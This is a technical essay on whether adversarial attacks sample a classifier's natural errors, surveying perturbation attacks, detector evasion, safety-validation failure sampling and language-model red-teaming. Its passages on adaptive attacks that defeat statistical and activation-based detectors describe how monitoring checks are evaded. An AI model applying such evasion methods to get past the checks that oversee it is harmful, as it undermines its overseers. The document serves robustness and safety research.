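Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are bugs rather than useful features. He trained ten additional networks and searched for changes that made the target classifier give the wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. This attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then trained one new classifier on images from the standard attack and another on images from his own. The first was 23.7% accurate on ordinary test images, and the second was 2.5% accurate. The second had instead learned to give each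 image the label of the next class on the list, such as "deer" for a cat, and it did so on 75.9% of test images.

Even in the standard version, some of the success may come from patterns that people can see. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the experiment to faint traces of robust features, meaning features that small changes do not easily erase.

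These experiments all concern perturbed images, which D would practically never produce and whose content depends on the attacker's search method. Nakkiran could remove the useful patterns because he controlled the search. An adversary that samples errors can't do this, because D and the classifier determine its outputs. A learner can learn from some perturbed images but not from those Nakkiran made without useful patterns, and neither result is evidence of whether it can learn from natural errors. Only Wallace's main experiment addresses natural errors.

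A second example from Nakkiran uses images that are all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. If a network is trained until it fits nearly every label, tiny changes to almost any test image flip its answer. A classifier that uses only colour errs only where the label is wrong, and nothing in the image marks those cases. Its sampled errors would therefore look exactly like natural inputs, in batches of any size. This example falls outside the realizable setting, since no rule predicts random labels, but it shows that severe vulnerability to perturbation can exist on a task where natural errors need have no structure.

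### From recognising an error to finding the right answer

In their reply to Wallace, Ilyas and colleagues suggest how a natural error can arise. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so classify a horse on grass as a frog. A new network that learns this cue from the mislabelled horse still classifies some frogs correctly, because the cue is useful on the whole. If this is typical, natural errors are inputs on which generally reliable cues point to the wrong class. These errors would have plenty of structure, but many correctly classified inputs would share it, and a learner that dropped the cue would make more new errors on frogs than it corrected on horses. To do better, it would need another cue that distinguishes frogs from horses on green backgrounds, which would require more labelled examples or better use of them.

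The classifier's lower-ranked guesses contain some information about the right answer. The ImageNet network that Bahat and colleagues used ranked the true class first on 81% of images and in its top five on 95.5%. When its first guess was wrong, the right answer was therefore in second to fifth place about three quarters of the time, out of 999 possible alternatives. At least one of those four places must hold the right answer for 19% or more of the errors.

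A defender that recognised a batch as consisting only of sampled errors could always give the guess in the best of the four places. It would then be right on at least 19% of the batch, while the original classifier would be right on none. On natural inputs, the same policy would be right at most 14.5% of the time, compared with 81% for the classifier's first guess.

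## How close attacks that perturb inputs come to sampling errors

The theorem about learning from random counterexamples assumes that the adversary samples exactly from the error distribution. Most practical attackers start from a natural input and search nearby for an error. In a preprint, Głuch and Urbanke argue that these attackers still come close to sampling errors. As evidence, they cite an artificial task on which an attack seems to spread its outputs evenly over the error set, and the failure of defences against practical attacks on real classifiers.

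### Errors on concentric spheres

The artificial task comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Each natural input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The main experiments use 500 dimensions. Because the experimenters know D exactly, they can search for errors on inputs that D can produce. Their attack takes small steps that make the classifier's answer worse, returns to the sphere after each step and stops at the first error.

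Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it then labelled 20 million new points without a mistake. Yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere, on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also prove that no classifier on this task can have a noticeable error rate and keep its errors far from most inputs. Of all error sets that cover a given share of a sphere, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of about 78 degrees. In 500 dimensions it begins at about 6 degrees, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator. The average distance from a random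 point on the inner sphere to the cap is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − η)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − η) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability η. At an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure its error rate, the distance to its nearest errors was close to this maximum.

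A network can come close to the maximum distance without having a cap-shaped error set, and at least two of these networks did, although Głuch and Urbanke take these results to show that the error sets are caps. If the errors of the first network formed a cap 0.18 away, the cap would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere. The network would then have made about 300 errors on the 10 million inner-sphere points in its test, but it made none. Its errors probably lie in smaller regions spread over the sphere. Another network used only the squares of its (rotated) inputs, so whenever it misclassified a point, it also misclassified the opposite point, and no small cap contains both.

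### Where on a cap the attack lands

Suppose a classifier's errors do form a single cap that covers 1% of the inner sphere. The starting points are uniform, so by symmetry the attack spreads its outputs evenly around the cap, as Głuch and Urbanke claim. However, it stops at the first error, so all its outputs lie at the cap's edge. Random errors lie at various depths, but in 500 dimensions most are also near the edge. Half are within 0.011 of it and 90% within 0.034, whereas the attack travels about 0.10 to reach it.

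Whether the attack's outputs count as close to sampled errors depends on the measure. The earth mover's distance is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. By this measure, natural inputs are about 0.12 away from the error distribution and the attack's outputs only 0.015. By total variation, the attack's outputs can be far from sampled errors. If the attack always stops within 0.001 of the edge, a detector that knows this limit can flag that narrow band and catch every output of the attack but only about 6% of sampled errors, so the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.94. Głuch and Urbanke mention both the earth mover's distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence as possible measures of how far an adversary deviates. If every output lies exactly on the edge, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the error distribution is infinite.

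The difference in depth also limits what a learner can gain from the attack, as the earlier cut-off task shows. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.49 and the learner's is 0.50. An attacker starts at 0.7, which both label +1, and moves down until the learner's answer changes. It stops just below the learner's cut-off, say at 0.4999. If the learner moves its cut-off to the attack's output each time, ten attacks reduce its error rate from 1% to 0.9%. Ten random counterexamples would reduce it to about 0.001% on average, even though random errors are only about 0.005 away from the attack's outputs.

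If there is more than one cap, an attack that takes the nearest error also greatly overrepresents rare kinds of error. Suppose one cap covers 1% of the sphere and a second, in a perpendicular direction, covers 0.1%. The second cap contains about 9% of sampled errors. But its edge is only slightly farther from the average point (0.138 instead of 0.104), so it is the nearer cap for about 29% of starting points. Even if the second cap covered only 0.01% of the sphere, it would be nearer for about 16% of starting points, although it would contain only 1% of sampled errors.

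All of this assumes that the attack stays on the sphere, but an ordinary attack limited only by straight-line distance can leave it. If the attack moves an input from the equator straight to a flat boundary 0.104 away, the input ends up 1.005 from the centre instead of 1. A detector can catch this by measuring the distance from the centre, without ever flagging a natural input.

### Errors in random noise

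For real images, the main evidence of closeness comes from random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image and counted how often a classifier mislabelled the result. If the classifier's boundary is flat and the error rate is μ, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23.

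The noise itself is much larger. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a typical noise pattern has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore almost 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. This is because only the component of the noise pointing at the boundary can produce an error, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many pixels the image has. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, so an attacker can leave it out.

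Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the behaviour of real networks fairly well, even though their boundaries are not flat. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they compared the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most images were close to the prediction. A theorem for images that already contain noise holds for error sets of any shape. If a classifier has an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

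The same paper reports that several published defences that had failed against attacks also failed to reduce errors in noise, while training on attacked images usually reduced errors from both. This suggests that attacks and noise often expose the same weakness. But errors can be much closer than the formula implies. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implies an error about 0.25 away. An attack aiming for that label found an error at 0.19, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

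Even where the formula holds, it describes errors on noisy photographs, and D may produce only clean ones. If all natural photographs came from a camera with this much noise, an attack on one of them would change only the component of the noise that points at the boundary. With a flat boundary, the result would be on average only 0.034 less deep in the error region than a random noisy error, much as on the spheres. If the photographs are clean, the attack's output resembles a random noisy error only in the direction of the boundary, because it is clean except for a change of length 0.23, whereas the noisy error has visible grain of length 39. An adversary that samples errors from D would not send noisy errors in that case either.

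### Leaving the data manifold

How close an attack comes to sampling errors thus depends on whether natural inputs vary in the directions that the attack uses. On the spheres, inputs vary equally in all directions along the surface, but handwritten digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off 1% of digits in the direction of greatest variation, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it. A set cut off in a direction with little variation contained only 0.01% of digits, yet the average digit was just 0.084 away. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors 1.3 away. The first hypothetical set was about five times farther away than that despite its slightly higher error rate, so the existence of natural errors alone does not explain why attacks on digits succeed so easily.

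The data manifold is the set of inputs that the natural process can produce. Researchers picture it as a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. An error off the manifold has zero probability under D, so an error-sampling adversary never sends it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because they knew the generating process, they could search for the natural image closest to each attacked one. That was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image at almost a right angle to the manifold. They got a similar result for real handwritten characters, although they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

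Increasing the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 reduced the networks' errors on new images but hardly changed how often ordinary attacks succeeded. The only clear exception was networks that had also trained on attacked images. If these attacks depended on natural errors, removing most of those errors should have made the attacks succeed less often.

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing the small set of numbers from which a generator produces an image, such as those that control a letter's position and slant, instead of the pixels. For real images, they had to train a generator for each class. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and the attack succeeded less often as the networks' natural error rate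 fell. Stutz and colleagues conclude that such examples are natural errors.

That describes the individual images better than their distribution. The attack starts from natural images and searches near them for images on which the network does badly, regardless of how often D produces them. Its outputs can therefore all be natural errors but occur in different proportions than they would under D. For real data, the generator may also produce images slightly off the manifold, which Stutz and colleagues suggest is why the link with natural errors was weaker for pictures of clothing.

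### Comparing attacked images with natural errors

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compares both kinds of attack directly with natural errors. It uses a synthetic dataset, Squiggles, in which each image shows a curve and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from a list of numbers and computes the correct label, so there are no labelling mistakes and practically no limit on training data. A network trained on 66 million images was 98.75% accurate on new ones.

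Kindermans and Staats measured the difficulty of an image by how much they had to change its underlying numbers before its true label changed. The smallest change they tested was enough to change the label for only 6% of all images, but for 53% of the network's natural errors. For many of these errors, the change from one label to another was hard for a person to see.

Attacks on the pixels produced errors that differed from natural ones. A barely visible change of length 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Almost any image was vulnerable, and borderline curves were about as common among the successful attacks as among images in general. An attack that stayed on the manifold by changing only the curve itself never reduced accuracy below 94.8%. Its errors were closer to the true boundary than typical images but farther from it than natural errors, so this attack did not reproduce the error distribution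 either.

Given these results, a detector that flags borderline curves would flag 53% of sampled errors and 6% of natural images, so it could easily recognise a batch of sampled errors. It would also flag about 6% of the pixel attack's images, so it could not tell them from natural images. A detector that flags images which no curve could produce would catch nearly all of the pixel attack's images, but no sampled errors.

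The difference largely disappeared when Kindermans and Staats trained a network on noisy images. The noise typically had length 4.8, so changes of length 0.15 were small compared with the variation the network had learned to handle. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on borderline curves, as natural errors are. This supports the camera example, because attacks came closer to natural errors once the training images varied in the directions the attacks used.

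It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs, where nobody can check exactly what D produces. The Squiggles training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's. Kindermans and Staats also note that training with noise gets harder as resolution rises, and that it helped much less when other researchers tried it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Statistical tests on batches

A defender who doesn't know the manifold can still test whether a batch of inputs differs from a natural batch. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. The test averages each of a large family of functions of the input over both batches and finds the largest difference between the two averages. It then estimates by repeated resampling how large a difference would arise by chance. The test needs no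 access to the classifier.

Grosse and colleagues applied a statistical test to handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data, using several attacks known at the time. As few as 50 attacked inputs per class were enough for the test to distinguish them from natural inputs.

The result shows that these attacks did not produce ordinary-looking inputs, but it does not show whether they sampled errors. Grosse and colleagues argue that attacked inputs must differ from the distribution a classifier has learned, because otherwise it would label them correctly. The same argument applies to natural errors. Finding out whether the attacks resemble error sampling would require running the test on 50 attacked inputs and 50 natural errors. If the test distinguished these too, the attacked inputs would have some detectable structure besides being errors.

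The test's success also depends heavily on the attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks which search harder for small changes can defeat their approach. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, report that the test failed to detect such an attack in batches of 100 digits, and even in a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack was not designed to hide the statistics that the test measures.

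### Detectors under adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. One detector, which used a network's internal activity, had caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images.

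Carlini and Wagner then let the attacker adapt to each detector, and all ten failed. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the changes that evaded the detectors were still too small to see. They concluded that no known property inherently distinguished adversarial examples from natural images.

A detector can work for a reason that has little to do with attacks. One used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most, and flagged images that varied unusually in the directions where natural images vary least. This worked on digits because the pixels around the border of a digit image are almost always black, and common attacks changed them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such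 border, the method found no difference between attacked and natural images.

Five years later, researchers were still testing some detectors only against attackers who ignored them, as Tramèr's reduction also suggested. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed an attack that does not have to be rebuilt for each detector. Its outputs follow the same distribution as natural inputs in the network's representations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute for each input. The attack has to match this distribution in all the layers at once, because inputs that match natural ones in one layer can still be unusual in another. It was built to evade detectors that examine whole batches, but it also worked against four that examine single inputs, two that detect changes in a data set, and one that detects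 unfamiliar kinds of input.

This matters for defences that rely on batches, because a larger batch gives the defender more evidence only if the attack's inputs differ from natural ones in something the detector measures.

### What evading a detector shows

Głuch and Urbanke infer from the failure of defences that attacks approximately sample the error distribution. A sound argument supports this inference. Error sampling has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from D of any attack that sends only errors, so such an attack is hardest to detect for someone who knows D only if it samples errors exactly.

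Real detectors do not know D, however, and each measures only a few properties of an input. An attack can match natural inputs in those properties and differ from them in others. The remaining difference can be large. In the experiments with generated letters, the attacked images had zero probability under D. A detector that could compute that probability would catch them all, but nobody has such a detector for photographs. The failure of ten detectors therefore shows that the attacker can control the properties those ten measured. Carlini and Wagner's conclusion is also about known differences from natural images, and their comparison did not include natural errors.

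An attack's success at evading a detector can even be evidence that it does not sample from the classifier's errors. Softmax confidence, which depends only on the network's final layer, typically detects errors with an AUROC of about 0.9. At that AUROC and a classifier error rate of 1%, some threshold flags sampled errors at least 54 percentage points more often than natural inputs. If the attack of Kaya and colleagues matches natural inputs in the final layer, that threshold flags its outputs no more often than natural inputs. The distribution of its outputs is then at least 0.54 from the error distribution in total variation, and a looser match would weaken this bound.

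Kalita and Singh found that attacked images, unlike natural errors, usually have higher confidence than clean ones, which supports the same conclusion for more ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner had seen something similar with a detector that scored how typical the network's representation of an image was. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

Another difficulty with the inference is that a classifier has only one error distribution, but an attacker can produce errors with many distributions. The detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 images from an attack not designed to evade it, but only about 2% from one that was. The distributions of images from the two attacks therefore differ by at least about 0.93 in total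 variation. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them is 0.46 or more from the error distribution, although both attacks reliably fool the same classifier.

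## How close attacks that select or generate natural inputs come to sampling errors

An attacker can search natural inputs for ones the classifier gets wrong, or train a generator to produce them, rather than perturb an input. The results may look ordinary and still differ from sampled errors, because the attacker may draw from a different source than D, prefer some errors to others, or miss whole kinds of error.

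### Filtering photographs

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gets wrong. The photographs cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own pictures, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, and selected clear pictures by hand.

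Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering with the networks, 1,452 remained after the limit of 15 photographs per wrong answer, and people selected 80 of those. The first step is close to rejection sampling. An attacker who stopped there, and required only one wrong answer per photograph, would sample exactly from the errors on iNaturalist's dragonflies. But the limit distorts the natural proportions of the errors, because the 1,452 photographs must include at least 97 different wrong answers. Suppose one wrong answer accounted for 2,000 of the 8,925 errors, or 22%. Its share would fall to about 1%, which puts the shortlist at least 0.21 from the original errors in total variation distance.

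Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how far ImageNet-A is from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spread of a network's representations of two sets of images. ImageNet's validation and test images are 0.99 apart, whereas ImageNet-A is about 50 from either, so a batch test should easily distinguish its photographs from ordinary ImageNet ones. However, ImageNet-A's photographs come from different websites than ImageNet's, and an unfiltered sample from those sites would probably differ from ImageNet too. To isolate the filter's effect, they would have to compare ImageNet-A with ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet errors, and they do not report that comparison.

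### Do one network's errors fool another?

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of normal ImageNet images from these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. Pre-training ResNet-50 on roughly ten times as much data raised its score to 11.4%, and a vision transformer reached 28.2%. The transformer dates from 2020, so these scores do not show how many of the photographs fool current models.

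The scores probably exaggerate how often ordinary errors carry over to another network. A photograph was kept only if both networks misclassified all ten crops and gave the right answer little confidence, so the filter favoured pictures that are hard for almost any similar network. A random draw from ResNet-50's errors would include more borderline pictures, which another network might well get right. Even ImageNet-A is far from a transferable attack in the formal sense, because a batch test could probably detect it.

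The photographs are errors with correct labels, so they can also be used for training. After Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on 80% of them, it still labelled fewer than 2% of the rest correctly. This is consistent with Głuch and Urbanke's theorem, because their learner requests new counterexamples each time its classifier changes, whereas ResNet-50 got one fixed set with about 30 photographs per class. But it shows that a learner may gain very little from a modest set of errors, particularly one chosen for variety.

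### Errors that people write

In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a second statement, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a passage and one of these three labels, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would get wrong. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in the second and third. Other people then checked the labels of the apparent errors and confirmed about half of them.

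In the first round, 18.3% of the writers' examples were confirmed model errors. In the second, against a stronger model (RoBERTa), only 8.1% were. A model trained on the same data got about 9% of an ordinary test set wrong, so examples written to fool the second-round model caused errors no more often than ordinary test questions did. The comparison is rough, because the passages were different and some of the ordinary errors may be labelling mistakes.

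The writers strongly influenced which errors turned up. The passages were a random sample, but each hypothesis depended on one person's idea of what might confuse the model, and a writer who found a trick could use it again. Some of these habits are detectable, since a RoBERTa model trained on data from all three rounds scored 53.7% on the full test set but only 49.7% on examples by writers whose work it had never seen. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) sorts the examples by the kinds of inference they require. Applying the same scheme to a model's ordinary errors would show how far the writers distorted the distribution, but nobody seems to have done this.

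Many of the errors that people wrote against one model carried over to others. In the third round, the writers faced a model picked at random from a group at each attempt. A model of the same kind scored 20.4% on the resulting test set, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, an older model, scored 28.9% on the errors written against RoBERTa in round two. Fewer errors carried over from BERT to RoBERTa, which got 47.6% of BERT's first-round errors right with the same ordinary training data. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the more extreme example of SWAG, a data set that fooled most models when it appeared but was soon solved by BERT.

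Training on labelled errors helped here. Adding the third round's training data and retraining RoBERTa on the whole collection raised its score on that round's test from 20% to 44%. The collection had about 163,000 training examples, compared with 6,000 in the ImageNet-A experiment, and some of them were examples the models had labelled correctly.

### The failure distribution in safety testing

Engineers who test self-driving vehicles and aircraft have their own reasons for wanting to sample errors. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) consider a system that acts over time in a simulator. A sequence of random disturbances x, such as sensor noise, affects each run, and p(x) describes how likely each sequence is. The simulator measures how close the system came to failing, for example by the smallest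 distance to another car, and a run below some threshold is a failure. The failure distribution is

p*(x) = 1[x causes a failure] · p(x)/η,

where the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and η is the probability of a failure. This is the error distribution, with p in place of D and the failures in place of the error set. The inputs are much longer, since one of the paper's tests adds noise to six readings of an aircraft's motion at each of 200 time steps. But there is no labelling to do, because the simulator can tell when an aircraft has hit the ground.

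Testers do not always want the whole distribution of failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method for either of the first two can succeed even if it returns the same failure every time.

Plain filtering samples from the failure distribution exactly, but it becomes very slow as failures get rarer. A typical relative error of r requires about (1 − η)/(ηr²) draws, according to a formula in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019). The last row of this table uses that formula.

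| Draws needed | η = 1% | η = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| For one failure, on average | 100 | 1 million |
| For 1,000 failures | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| To estimate η with a typical error of 10% | 9,900 | 100 million |

If a person had to label every input, at ten seconds each, finding one error would take about 17 minutes at a 1% error rate and almost 70 working weeks of 40 hours at a rate of one in a million. Simulators are faster, but in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) still needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions in one traffic scenario. Delecki and colleagues used 2 billion runs, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core, for a simulated moon lander that failed about once in 1.8 million runs.

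### Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Importance sampling draws from another distribution, q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change by giving each failure x the weight p(x)/q(x). The average weight over all draws, counting runs that did not fail as zero, estimates η. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) notes that the variance is smallest when q is the failure distribution. The variance is then zero because every weight equals η, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But anyone who could compute that weight would already know η, so in practice testers look for a q close to the failure distribution.

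The weights can also restore natural proportions. Suppose 90% of a car's failures are rear-end collisions and 10% are side collisions, but q produces the two equally often. The rear-end collisions then have nine times the weight on average, and resampling in proportion to weight restores the 90 to 10 ratio. But if q never produces a side collision, no weighting can add one, and no one could tell from the sample that side collisions are missing.

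This is a danger for adaptive methods, which repeatedly refit q to the failures they have found. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) warns that these methods are not guaranteed to converge and that the error in their estimates can be unbounded. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) proposes mixing several distributions that concentrate on failures with a broad one, to keep exploring elsewhere. This method needs no initial failures or prior knowledge of where failures lie.

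Multilevel splitting instead approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Norden and colleagues start with a set of draws from p and discard a fixed share, say half, that came least close to failing. They replace these with copies of the rest, then randomly alter the copies in a way that preserves the distribution p among runs at least as close to failing as the cutoff. If each round halves the probability, 20 rounds reach about one in a million. The relative variance of the estimate grows as log(1/η), compared with 1/η for plain filtering. When η falls from 1% to one in a million, this variance becomes 10,000 times larger with filtering and three times larger with splitting.

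Norden and colleagues used this method to estimate that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, would have one dangerous event per 1,250 miles in simulated highway traffic. The estimate took about a hundredth of the simulations plain sampling would have needed. The runs that survive to the end approximately follow the failure distribution, but the method can miss some kinds of failure if it starts with too few draws or if the random alterations do not explore widely enough.

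Both steps are harder when attacking a classifier. Splitting needs a measure of how close an input is to being an error, and the classifier's confidence in the true label would work. But the attacker would need to know the true label of every altered input, and a random change can turn a legitimate email into spam. This problem doesn't arise in a simulator, where the definition of a collision stays the same whatever the disturbances are.

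Researchers have also applied these methods to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) would be a particular rare token. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, searching for inputs often finds none that produce the rare token. The method it proposes applies splitting to the model's internal activity, using a fitted approximation of how that activity is distributed. This method estimates a probability without finding any text that causes the event, so an attacker could not use it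 to sample errors.

### Generators trained on failures

A third approach is to train a generator to produce failures. Delecki and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data. They train it on the runs closest to failure, use it to generate new runs, and retrain it on the closest of these. They also collected 1,000 true failures for each task by plain sampling, so they could check how well the generator matched them.

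They used two measures, both based on a neighbourhood around each true failure that extends to its fifth-nearest true failure. Density is high if generated samples fall where true failures are common. Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated sample in their neighbourhood. On a ground-collision system for a fighter aircraft, 69% of the generator's outputs caused failures, with a density of 0.89 and a coverage of 0.98. An older method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. On the moon lander, it caused a failure 91% of the time, but its coverage was only 0.03.

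A perfect generator would have a coverage of about 0.97, because the samples around a true failure would be equally likely to be true or generated, and the five nearest would all be true about one time in 32. The aircraft result is therefore close to the best possible. But high scores do not guarantee correct proportions. Suppose a generator produced one half of the failure distribution only 25% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. Its density would still be about 1 and its coverage about 0.93, although its total variation distance from the failure distribution would be 0.25. A defender who could tell the two halves apart would notice the imbalance in a batch of 100.

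Wang and colleagues found larger gaps when they trained a similar generator for cars at an intersection. In the scenario that had required 707 million runs, 21% of the generator's samples caused collisions, and the samples had a density of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.80. But for cars approaching from the west, coverage was only 0.43, so more than half of the true failures had no generated sample nearby.

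On harder systems, nobody has the true failures needed for such a check. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, and 2,000 plain simulations produced no collision. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the failures all followed a few similar patterns and relied on improbable noise. The diffusion method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved much likelier noise. They therefore seem closer to the failure distribution, although Warner and colleagues could not measure how close.

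p may also be wrong. Warner and colleagues deliberately used the largest sensor errors a safety specification would permit, not the errors of a real sensor, so even a perfect sample of failures under that assumption would differ from the truck's failures on the road.

### Tilting a generator towards failure

If a generator already produces realistic inputs, an attacker can steer it towards failures without retraining it from scratch. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) analyse the steering as multiplying the probability of each input by exp(β · S(x)) and rescaling, where S(x) is a score that should be higher for inputs closer to failure and β sets the strength of the steering. They prove that among all distributions with at least a given average score, the tilted one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original.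 This resembles the earlier result that error sampling has the smallest divergence among attacks that send only errors, but it sets a minimum average score instead of requiring every input to be an error.

If the score is 1 for errors and 0 for everything else, the tilted distribution is a mixture of natural inputs and sampled errors, so the attacker is exactly the mixing adversary. With an error rate of 1% and β = 5, about 60% of the outputs are errors, and these keep their natural proportions relative to one another. But computing such a score requires knowing which inputs are errors, so in practice the score is graded and gives some errors more weight than others. At β = 1, if one error scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of their frequencies is about 7.4 times the natural ratio.

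Image generators built to produce misclassified pictures work in a similar way. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses a diffusion model and adjusts the image at each generation step to make the target classifier favour a chosen wrong label. *NatADiff* (2025) is also designed to produce natural-looking adversarial images, and *VENOM* (2025) guides the generator with text.

These attacks should come closer to D than one that changes pixels freely, since the generator has learned what natural images look like. But pushing towards a wrong label tends to produce high-confidence errors, whereas the classifier is usually less confident in its natural errors than in its correct answers. The images may also stop showing the intended class. If a generator meant to draw a cat produces something that people would call a dog, the classifier's answer of "dog" is not an error.

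No one appears to have published a comparison of such images with the natural errors of the classifier they fool. The measures that Delecki and colleagues used would be a good start, and natural errors are plentiful. The ImageNet classifier that Bahat and colleagues studied got 19% of images wrong, so about 5,300 labelled photographs would supply 1,000 of them.

### Prompts in proportion to a score

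Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its developers can fix it. When researchers use ordinary reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that cause another to give harmful answers, the first model often ends up repeating a few prompts that work. *Flow of Spans* (2026) explains that generative flow networks (GFlowNets) avoid this by learning to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with twice the reward of another should appear only twice as often, so training favors many different prompts.

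*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) includes tests with a reward that multiplies a prompt's score by its probability under a reference language model. If the score were 1 for every prompt that caused a failure and 0 for all others, and the reference model exactly matched the distribution of users' prompts, the target would be the distribution of user prompts that cause failures, and sampling from it would be error sampling.

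Neither condition holds in practice. The reference model only approximates what users write, and the score usually comes from a classifier that rates how toxic the answer is. Researchers also adjust how strongly the score counts, for example by changing β in a weight of exp(score/β). If two equally common prompts have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the first appears 1.35 times as often as the second at β = 1, and about 20 times as often at β = 0.1.

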